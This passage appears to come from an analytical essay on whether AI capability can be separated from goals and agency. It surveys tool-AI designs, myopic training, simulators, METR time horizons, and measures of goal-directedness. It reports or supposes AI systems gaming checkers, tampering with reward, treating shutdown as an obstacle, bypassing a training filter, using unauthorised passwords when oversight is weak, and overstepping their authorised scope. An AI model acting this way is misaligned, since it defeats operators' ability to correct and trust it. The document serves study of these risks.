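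Drexler accepts that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would tend to seek resources and preserve itself, but he denies that high capability requires such a goal. Evolution made self-preservation basic to animals because those without it left no descendants, whereas developers select models for how well they perform tasks.

The scheme depends on someone dividing large goals into small tasks. The ministry could assign a bounded task such as "supply the north this week", but it could also assign "eradicate measles", which is not bounded in any useful sense. Dividing that goal up is a difficult planning problem, which the ministry would probably give to an AI system. Drexler answers that several systems would compete at this job while others looked for faults, and that people could discard any proposal. Safety would then depend on institutions as well as on the systems. The arrangement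 seems workable for a careful health ministry, but less so for an owner who wants a system to make money with as little supervision as possible.

The ministry would also lose some coordination by using separate services. A single agent can track the whole campaign and respond to a flood without passing information between a forecaster, a planner, an official and a routing service. The delay from passing that information along could be serious when speed decides the outcome, as in a cyberattack. The services could also help someone build a dangerous agent, as Drexler's 2019 report acknowledges. Drexler has since said that language models may make general agents easier to build than he had thought. Even if nobody builds such an agent, the services together might behave like one.

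*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* argues that a single service could not turn into a general agent simply by becoming more capable. The argument uses a standard philosophical model in which beliefs represent the world and desires dispose an agent to change it. Looking out of the window can give you the belief that it is raining, but not the desire for rain. A new desire has to come from an existing desire or from some outside influence. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than any human, "desires" a winning position on a digital board, and from this it can derive a desire to move a particular pawn. It cannot derive a desire to win chess matches in general, which might lead it to persuade people to play.

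The same reasoning suggests that a routing service could come to "want" to avoid a flooded road but not to run the ministry. The reasoning applies best to a system that is in use and no longer being trained. Further training is an outside influence, so the argument doesn't rule out developers instilling broader desires by accident. In a related case the paper discusses, a machine that makes pig iron looks specialised only because it is not yet very intelligent. If it were more intelligent, its goal could lead it to do almost anything, including digging up iron ore under people's homes. The paper considers such a mistake unlikely, but an official could easily type "maximise vaccinations", which also sounds like a specialised goal.

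### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose to remove goals from the core of the system altogether. Their Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses these theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system doesn't have to settle on one theory. Roughly, the probability it gives to an answer is

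P(answer) = Σ P(theory, given the data) × P(answer, if the theory is true)

where the sum runs over the theories. This is the same kind of weighted average as in Solomonoff induction.

Suppose few people in a district are getting vaccinated, and the system gives a 60% probability to the theory that the clinic is too far away and 40% to the theory that people distrust the vaccine. Mobile clinics would have a 90% chance of solving the problem if the first theory is true and a 20% chance if the second is. The system answers that mobile clinics have a 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% chance of success. It can explain how it got this number, but it doesn't recommend mobile clinics or order any.

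Bengio and colleagues also want to use the system as a guardrail on agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit that people set. Suppose an agent proposes to use a batch of vaccine that spent an hour outside the refrigerator. The Scientist AI assigns a 95% probability to a theory under which the batch is safe, and 5% to a theory under which it has a 40% chance of harming someone. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, so a limit of 1% blocks the batch. A system that accepted only the most probable theory would have allowed it.

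The design includes several measures to stop agency from emerging. The training objective doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, so the system can't improve its score by changing the events it predicts. As with the counterfactual oracle, users can ask for predictions about a world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. The system also keeps no persistent state between questions, so a standing goal can't build up during use. Of the four assumptions, Scientist AI keeps rapid learning and removes the other three. It can't act, and it can't follow a project over time unless people or other software supply the memory.

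Bengio and colleagues claim that more computing power would make the system both safer and more accurate, because the training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. This matters because many people expect more capable agents to be more dangerous. But the guarantee applies to the best solution, which a real neural network would only approximate. If the approximation were poor in unfamiliar situations, the estimates of harm would be least reliable where the ministry most needed them. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so experiments are still needed to find out how well the approximation would work.

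A Scientist AI that checks an agent's actions may make the agent safer, but this is limited evidence that a system could be superintelligent without goals, because the combined system still has the agent's goal. Bengio and colleagues present this use as a pragmatic option if society builds agents anyway. Their larger claim is that a Scientist AI could speed up research by itself, because predictions are enough to work out which experiment would be most informative.

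### Systems that look only a short way ahead

A myopic system considers only the short-term consequences of its actions. It may have a goal, learn quickly and control resources, but it doesn't make long-term plans. Genewein and colleagues think myopia could in principle prevent a system from seeking resources or trying to preserve itself, "at least to some degree".

One way to build such a system is to ensure that nothing outside a short period can affect its reward. In a design that Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter published in 2020, the operator sits with the AI in a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and the AI maximises only the reward it receives before then. It could try to influence the outside world through the operator, but any effects would come too late to increase its reward.

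Like the antibiotic system that looked only one month ahead, a myopic system will pass up actions whose benefits come later. If it counts only today's deliveries, it won't spend a day repairing a cold store, even if the repair would raise deliveries from 1,000 doses a day to 1,500 from then on.

A person can supply the missing foresight. In MONA, a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, the system optimises only the immediate reward for each step, but that reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. An official who understands cold stores could give the repair a high score today, and the system would then make the repair for that immediate reward.

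MONA differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in how it treats tricks that take several steps. Suppose that relabelling old doses on Monday makes Friday's report look excellent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for Friday's report would also reinforce Monday's relabelling. With MONA, the reward for Monday's step depends only on what the official thinks of it on Monday, and she is unlikely to approve. The drawback is that a brilliant step will also go unrewarded if she can't see the point of it. A myopic system could still be superhuman at tasks where someone can judge each step, but its long-range strategy would be about as good as its overseer's. The overseer could ask other AI systems to help her judge, but then those systems would be doing the long-range planning.

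### Predictors that imitate many characters

The designs described so far try to prevent or limit goals. Simulators, a 2022 essay published under the pseudonym janus, argues that language models trained only to predict text already separate capability from goals in a different way. Such a model learns to continue whatever text it receives. Given the start of a health minister's speech promoting vaccines, it continues in the minister's voice, and given the start of a pamphlet against vaccines, it continues the case against them. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a minister and a virus but favour neither. It calls the model a "simulator" and the characters the model produces "simulacra".

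If a language model is viewed as a simulator of characters, goals belong to the characters, who may plan far ahead or seek resources within the text. The simulator has no standing goal that lasts from one character to the next, so on this view it makes little sense to ask what the model wants.

Pure prediction limits what a system can do. If officials ask a pure predictor for a vaccine plan, it will produce what a person would probably have written, including the mistakes. It may have the information needed for a better plan but not output one, because a better plan would be a less likely continuation. Describing the author as the greatest epidemiologist in history may not solve this, because the training data contain no examples of what a superhuman epidemiologist would write. Predicting text can still require more skill than writing it, because predicting the results of a chemistry experiment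 well requires some knowledge of chemistry, while the author only had to copy them from a notebook.

The argument also provides less safety than it seems to. A simulated character with a goal works like an agent for as long as the simulation lasts, and its actions have real effects if software connects the text to real trucks and bank accounts. Gwern says he considered the idea that a tool's internal planning might produce agents mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could play agents. Drexler also finds this worrying, because a model that can imitate many kinds of people can imitate a dangerous one.

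The distinction can be useful even if characters may be dangerous. If the goals belong to a character, changing the opening text may change them, whereas a goal built into the network would be much harder to change. However, the essay was about models that had learned only to predict. Developers now train their models further to behave as one particular assistant and to complete tasks, so the same character appears in nearly every conversation.

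### Would agents do better anyway?

Gwern's objection applies to all these designs. He argues that agents will be both more useful and more intelligent than tools, so people who rely on tools will lose to people who use agents.

Gwern offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always refrain from acting and just answer questions, so it can do whatever a tool does, and it can do better where acting helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof doesn't show how large the advantage is, or that the agent needs a goal that outlasts the task.

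Gwern's more informative argument is that choosing actions makes a system better at learning. Suppose vaccines are delivered to 1,000 clinics along a road, and the journey is so long that they spoil partway. A system that picks each test after seeing the last result can find the first clinic with spoiled vaccine in 10 tests, since each test halves the number of possibilities. A system that chose all its tests in advance would have to test all 1,000 clinics to be sure of finding it. He gives many other examples from statistics and machine learning, including programs that choose which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate, and which data to learn from.

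These examples show that choosing is valuable, but few of them need a goal about the outside world. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes two ways an oracle can be agentic. It may control its own work, by breaking a question into parts, checking partial results and deciding when to stop. It may also have access to an environment that it can inspect or change. An oracle with only the first ability could gain much of what Gwern describes without access to the trucks. Testing the clinics requires contact with the world, but a predictor could name the most informative clinic to test next and a nurse could do the test. This loop has an assigned goal, to find where the vaccine spoils, and it ends after 10 tests.

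Another reply is that a language model gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and that building an agent around the model adds relatively little. Gwern answers that people wrote the text while pursuing goals, so the model learns agency along with everything else. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, makes the stronger claim that training systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intended. This claim is about the effects of training, so it could be true even if every design in this section is possible.

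Gwern argues on economic grounds that keeping people involved slows everything down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision of a trading program, making the program infinitely fast would at most double the overall speed. People can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where humans and programs played as teams, the humans at first helped a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, including errors as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

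In chess, though, everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Officials running a vaccine campaign have to decide whether a remote village should wait so that they can reach more people sooner in a city, and faster calculation can't settle that. Drexler therefore thinks human oversight of such decisions adds value, and sees little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. The delay from keeping people involved also varies a great deal. If an official takes an hour to approve a delivery and the truck takes two days to arrive, removing the official saves about 2% of the time.

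## Do training and commercial demand produce agency along with capability?

Even if a superintelligence without goals is possible, people may never build one. According to the causal version of the bundling claim, the methods developers use to make systems more capable also make them more agentic, and customers will pay for the result. Gwern argued that agents will outcompete tools. Another argument, based on how developers train language models, could hold even if nobody set out to build an agent.

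### What long tasks reward

Developers train a modern language model in two main stages. First, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Then developers use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks such as moving a hospital's appointment records to a new database. The model makes many attempts, a program tests whether each new database works, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

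Something nearly always goes wrong on a long task, such as a password expiring or 300 patient records having no date of birth. Suppose one version of a model has a 10% chance of giving up at each obstacle, another has a 1% chance, and they are otherwise equally good. On a task with one obstacle, they succeed 90% and 99% of the time, so persistence barely affects the score. With ten obstacles the figures are 35% and 90%, and with fifty they are 0.5% and 61%. Reinforcement learning therefore favours a model that keeps going more strongly as the training tasks get longer.

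Some evidence links this kind of flexibility to success. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, adapted from developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The result is preliminary. It also doesn't show that adaptability caused the success, because more capable models tend to do better at almost everything.

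Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that this correlation is close to a tautology. He says a system "wants" an outcome in a behavioural sense if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has feelings or how it works inside. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A system that succeeds at long tasks has to keep returning to its target in much the same way when something unexpected happens. For example, a system moving a hospital's records would never finish if it switched to an unrelated task whenever a password failed.

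Soares also claims that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it on, though he says he gives even less argument for this than for his first claim. His example is that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. He concludes that a system that has the wrong target and is very good at getting round obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

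Yudkowsky and Soares tie the argument more closely to training in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training can produce wants without developers selecting for them, because developers select for finished work, and persistently pursuing a target is an effective way to finish work. The same persistence helps with thousands of different tasks, so training keeps strengthening it.

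A later reviewer of Soares's essay thought its main point was correct but already familiar. Language models didn't pursue long-term goals by themselves, which relieved safety researchers, and couldn't run a company, which disappointed investors. The reviewer pointed out that these are the same observation, so progress toward models that can run a company makes the safety researchers' problem worse.

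### Whose goal is it?

Soares's definition doesn't distinguish a goal that someone assigns from one that the system keeps. Like the plain drug designer, a language model that only answers questions can behave like an agent once ordinary software carries out its answers. The combined system then wants, in Soares's sense, to move the records, but the model alone may want nothing. Defenders of the argument accept this and say that a system that wanted only what its instructions specified would be very safe but still count as wanting things.

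Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what follows from "wanting". The argument from long tasks gives good reason to expect a system to be strongly goal-directed while it is working, but much less reason to expect it to have a standing goal, because it can finish a long task with an assigned goal and then stop.

Training on varied tasks penalises some standing goals. A system that always tried to build working databases would score badly when its next task was to summarise a chemistry paper. To score well across tasks, a system has to pursue either whatever its current instructions request or something all the tasks have in common, such as a checker's approval. Both goals earn the same scores as long as the checker is accurate, but an inaccurate checker can reward work that doesn't follow the instructions. If it only counts the records in a new database, for example, a system can win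 approval by copying one patient's record 40,000 times.

Some long tasks also need less steering than they seem to. One of Soares's examples is a long book series with a lot of foreshadowing. A writer can decide on the ending, write it down, and refer to it when planting hints in each volume, which splits one long problem into many short ones. Designing a bridge is similar, because the site doesn't change in response to the design. The argument is strongest for tasks such as running a business, where other people react and a plan may quickly become useless.

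A system with a strong drive to finish its work could also have drives that restrain it. The reviewer of Soares's essay suggests that a system might want both to reach a distant goal and to act with integrity, and that integrity could prevail when the two conflict. Alternatively, the drive to finish might work internally in a way that doesn't extend to deceiving the system's operators. The reviewer considers both possible in principle, but the second hard to achieve in practice.

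### The debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, questioned the link between intelligence and agency in a written debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. Ngo thought that developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less agentic. Humans evolved having to look after themselves all day, whereas developers can train a system on mathematics problems. He expected that an AI trained to prove theorems could far surpass people without having any goals about the outside world. He thought GPT-3 was some evidence for his view, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic.

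Yudkowsky replied that the skills have more in common than they appear to. Developers could build a system that only drives red cars, but training it to drive them well would also give it the basic ability to drive blue ones. Mathematicians pursue goals too, because they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Science involves even more goal pursuit, because designing an experiment means searching for an action whose results will distinguish between two hypotheses. A system that learned to design experiments in a laboratory would already have much of what it needed to plan elsewhere.

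The two agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky said someone could plausibly build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't agentic, and that this would be a lot easier than making other powerful systems safe. But he didn't think theorem-proving alone could protect the world from the more dangerous systems that would follow, and he expected the profitable tasks to be riskier than theorem-proving. Ngo was willing to suppose that some level of intelligence requires reasoning that leads a system to pursue real-world goals. But he thought that level was probably far enough above human intelligence for AI systems to help solve the safety problem first.

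Ngo and Yudkowsky also discussed whether limits in training would carry over into use. Ngo suggested that a system trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that an earlier language model had learned to use about 380 words or word fragments of context but could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase. If long tasks generalised equally well, a system trained on one-day projects might stay on track for ten days, so developers couldn't treat the length of the training tasks as a firm limit.

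In a later write-up, Ngo said most of his probability of catastrophe came from systems trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning. He thought these were a long way off, because real feedback on long projects arrives slowly and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky didn't expect building the environments to be much of an obstacle.

Since then, AI systems have become much better at mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. This progress fits Ngo's forecast about theorem-proving, but it doesn't show that AI systems are gaining mathematical skill without agency, because developers now train the same general-purpose models to prove theorems and to operate computers.

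According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses support Ngo's view that a system can acquire the abilities its training rewards without acquiring others that people would expect to accompany them. They may be temporary, though, if developers later find ways to train judgement.

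### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alexander Turner, who proved the theorems about power-seeking with his colleagues, argued in 2022 that reward "is not the optimization target". Reinforcement learning selects for high scores, but on his account the finished system need not pursue them, because reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and these may have nothing to do with reward.

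Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever computations the robot just ran. The robot was probably recognising trash and moving its arm, so it becomes more inclined to do both. If the robot later learns how the button works, it still has no obvious reason to seize the button. A robot that cares about clean floors would have a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it without doing any work would train the robot to care about pressing buttons.

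Turner, like Soares, points to evolution as a counterexample to the objection that training selects for reward and so should produce systems that want reward. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a system earns a reward only when it reaches a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours wanting to reach red things as much as wanting reward.

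Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their early reasoning may concern reward, and training could strengthen that reasoning. He distinguishes reward-seeking from the more common fault of meeting a badly written test in an unintended way. The model that copies one patient's record 40,000 times has that fault, whereas a model that broke into the checking program and changed its own score would be tampering with its reward. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to lead a model step by step towards such tampering, and the model did it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

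His argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a network towards behaviour that has earned reward. A system that searches possible actions for the one with the highest predicted score, as AIXI does in theory, pursues its score much more literally.

Turner and Soares agree that a trained system need not aim for what its developers rewarded. Soares concludes that developers can't choose a system's goal by choosing its reward. Turner draws the more practical lesson that developers should ask what each reward will strengthen. On either view, we can't tell whether a system has a standing goal, or what that goal is, just from knowing that developers trained it for high scores.

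### Training a system to stop and ask

Developers can also reward a system for leaving some obstacles in place. Suppose the model moving the hospital's records can't open one old file, but finds an administrator's password in a script. In 80% of such cases, the hospital would be happy for the model to use the password. Finishing the job without asking earns 1 point, and asking first earns 0.7 because of the delay. If a reviewer discovers that the model used a password it should have left alone, the model loses 5 points instead.

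If reviewers catch every violation, going ahead earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2, so training favours asking. If they catch only one violation in ten, the other nine look like successes. Going ahead then earns an average of 0.8 + 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5)) = 0.88, so training favours using the password. With these numbers, asking is the better policy only if reviewers catch more than a quarter of violations.

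Training on long tasks doesn't have to produce a system that treats people as obstacles, because developers can reward one response to an expired password and a different response to an instruction to stop. But reinforcement learning is easiest to scale up where a program checks the results, and a program that only tests whether the database works doesn't check how the model got into the file and can't answer the model's questions.

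### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model should complete at a given success rate. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. People first do the tasks to establish how long each takes. METR then runs the model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

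In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. It reported that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

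How long a task takes can be very different from how far ahead it requires planning, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon doesn't necessarily plan 16 hours ahead, though people sometimes assume it does. Translating a 500-page manual might take a person three months, but the translator rarely has to think beyond the current chapter. Deciding whether to approve a mortgage might take 20 minutes, though the consequences last for 25 years. A model may also finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in much less time, and may succeed by taking many short steps and keeping good notes.

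The time horizon also measures what a model can do with an assigned goal, so it doesn't show what the model would do without one. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR treats this as a separate question and says it is exploring ways to assess whether systems would take catastrophic actions in practice, as well as whether they could.

A simple model shows what the measurements can tell us about persistence. Suppose a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of completing a task of length t is

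0.5^(t/h)

This equals 80% when t is h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32h, so a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours should come with an 80% horizon of at least 5.2 hours. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it from METR's chart as a round 4 hours, which is still well below the prediction.

As tasks get longer, the model's success rate falls more gradually than it would if the failure rate were constant. The model fails surprisingly often on fairly short tasks, given how well it does on long ones. One explanation is that it detects and corrects its mistakes, so a longer task gives it more chances both to fail and to recover.

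A mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 64 hours on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each kind. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 12 hours and its 80% horizon is about 2.7 hours. The ratio is 0.22, close to the measured one, although this model never recovers from a mistake. We therefore can't infer how persistent a system is from the two horizons alone.

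Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The increase from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings, and roughly three are below 30 minutes.

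### How much autonomy people are buying

Commercial pressure for autonomy can grow as AI improves. Genewein and colleagues point out that cognitive tasks which still need people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 of which people spend on checks and decisions. Halving those 20 hours would save 10% of the total time. If AI cuts the other 80 hours to 2, the same change saves 10 of the remaining 22 hours, or 45%.

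Large companies are adopting AI agents. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling them up, compared with 27% a year earlier. However, only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit.

AI developers are among the heaviest users of their own systems. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

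In an outside assessment, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that people remained in control and mostly used the models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Readers have to take much of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

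If the estimate is roughly right, it counts against the idea that people must hand over their goals to get large benefits from AI. Anthropic apparently doubled its pace while its researchers still directed the work. But Anthropic is increasingly letting Claude lead that work, as one would expect if human direction were becoming the bottleneck.

OpenAI's experience also shows how much help agents still need. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours required human intervention. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 9 minutes in Google's internal work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. By his calculation, projections from METR's benchmark are 41 times too high for Google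 and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

Some of that gap comes from how people measure task length. METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to factors of about four and three. Real work would still be harder than the benchmark, and supervisors would still have good reason to assign it in small pieces.

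Developers have also restricted autonomy when it caused trouble. After AI agents took part in several hacking incidents in 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. In September OpenAI said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that it did so because an agent had got past a filter during training. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

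OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This fits Grace's expectation that commercial incentives would discourage systems that overstep, though the decision depended on testers noticing the problem.

Most customers want a system that persists with its task but doesn't overstep it. A hospital moving its records will pay for an agent that can cope with 300 missing dates of birth, but not for one that borrows another hospital's server. Developers therefore have a reason to build agents that pursue assigned goals strongly, and to prevent standing goals, which would outlast the task. The two kinds of goal are harder to keep separate when the assignment has no end date, such as keeping the hospital's appointment system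 running. For as long as that contract lasts, the agent has reasons to replace disks before they fail, reserve spare computing capacity and prepare for next winter's patients.

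## Do AI models become more goal-directed as they become more capable?

Training on long tasks should make AI models better at pursuing assigned goals, but it might also give them standing goals that nobody intended. To find out whether models become more goal-directed as they improve, researchers have to measure goal-directedness separately from skill. They have tried several methods, and the results conflict, partly because the methods measure different things.

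### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who knows nothing about mice gives each direction a probability of 1/2. An observer who thinks the mouse is after the cheese, but sometimes makes mistakes, can give the cheese's direction a probability of 0.8. To compare the two observers, we take the average logarithm of the probability that each gave to what the mouse actually did:

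Without the goal: ln 0.5 = −0.69

With the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two directions, and a mouse that chose at random would score 0.

Doubling the value that the mouse supposedly puts on cheese doesn't change the mouse's score, and a system always scores 0 for an outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's position predicts its movements just as well. The maximum score rises with the number of choices (ten such choices allow a score of 6.9), so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare.

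The measure partly answers Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random scores 0 whatever utility function we propose, because no goal predicts its next twitch better than guessing. But a robot that keeps twitching left, right, right would get the maximum score if we allowed a utility function that rewards only that sequence. When the goal is unknown, the method searches a set of candidate utility functions, so the result depends on which candidates the researchers include.

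### Separating ability from effort

A score of 0.19 could also come from a mouse that always tries to reach the cheese but has a poor sense of smell. Tom Everitt and colleagues addressed this problem in 2025 by measuring goal-directedness relative to the abilities a task requires, according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

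Suppose that in separate tests the drug designer chooses the right experiment 90% of the time and reads the result correctly 90% of the time. If it uses both abilities fully, a project that requires it to do each once should succeed about 81% of the time. If only 60% of projects succeed, the designer is achieving about three quarters of what its abilities allow. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models was distinct from performance and carried over from one task to another. A model could therefore become more capable without becoming more goal-directed in this sense.

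Arghal and colleagues also looked inside a model, GPT-OSS-20B, which is a fairly small model from OpenAI. They gave it text maps of square grids with walls, and it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 7 squares wide, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest, 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the goal's location explains the model's moves better than a fixed habit, such as drifting to the right.

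In some grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes interfered with the assigned goal.

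The researchers then trained small neural networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes identified roughly 70% to 75% of squares correctly and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so some of the model's mistakes may have been good moves based on an inaccurate internal map. But overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the probes may have missed some of the model's information about the grid.

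There were also signs of planning. Probes predicted the model's next move 42% of the time before the model had reasoned about it and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% by chance. They predicted all of the next five moves correctly about 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. However, altering the activity in a single layer didn't change what the model did, so the researchers couldn't establish that the model used the information the probes had found. And because they tested only one model, their results don't show whether goal-directedness increases with capability.

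### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess", meaning that a single goal explains their behaviour less well, and he tested the idea with a survey. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of AI models, organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five other people ranked them by intelligence and six more ranked them by coherence, none of them knowing his hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

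The survey recorded only the impressions of a few people. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, looked for the same pattern in the mistakes of AI models. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. The variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

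error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 milligrams. A model that always answers 110 has a bias² of 100 and a variance of 0, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so its bias² is 0, its variance is 100 and its error-incoherence is 1. The two models have the same total error, but averaging many answers would reduce only the second model's error.

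Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all available by summer 2025. The tasks included software repairs and questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They took at least 30 samples for each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they measured bias and variance using versions suited to probabilities, and they let the OpenAI and Anthropic models give a probability for each option. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests the repaired program passed.

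Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. When they split repeated attempts at the same question into a longer and a shorter half, the two halves had similar accuracy, but the errors in the longer half varied more. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose because its variance was among the highest, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers across samples.

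Telling models to reason for longer, by contrast, improved their performance and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself caused error-incoherence, a larger reasoning budget should have increased it. One possible explanation is that models reason for longer unprompted when they are stuck, while a larger budget gives them more chance to correct mistakes.

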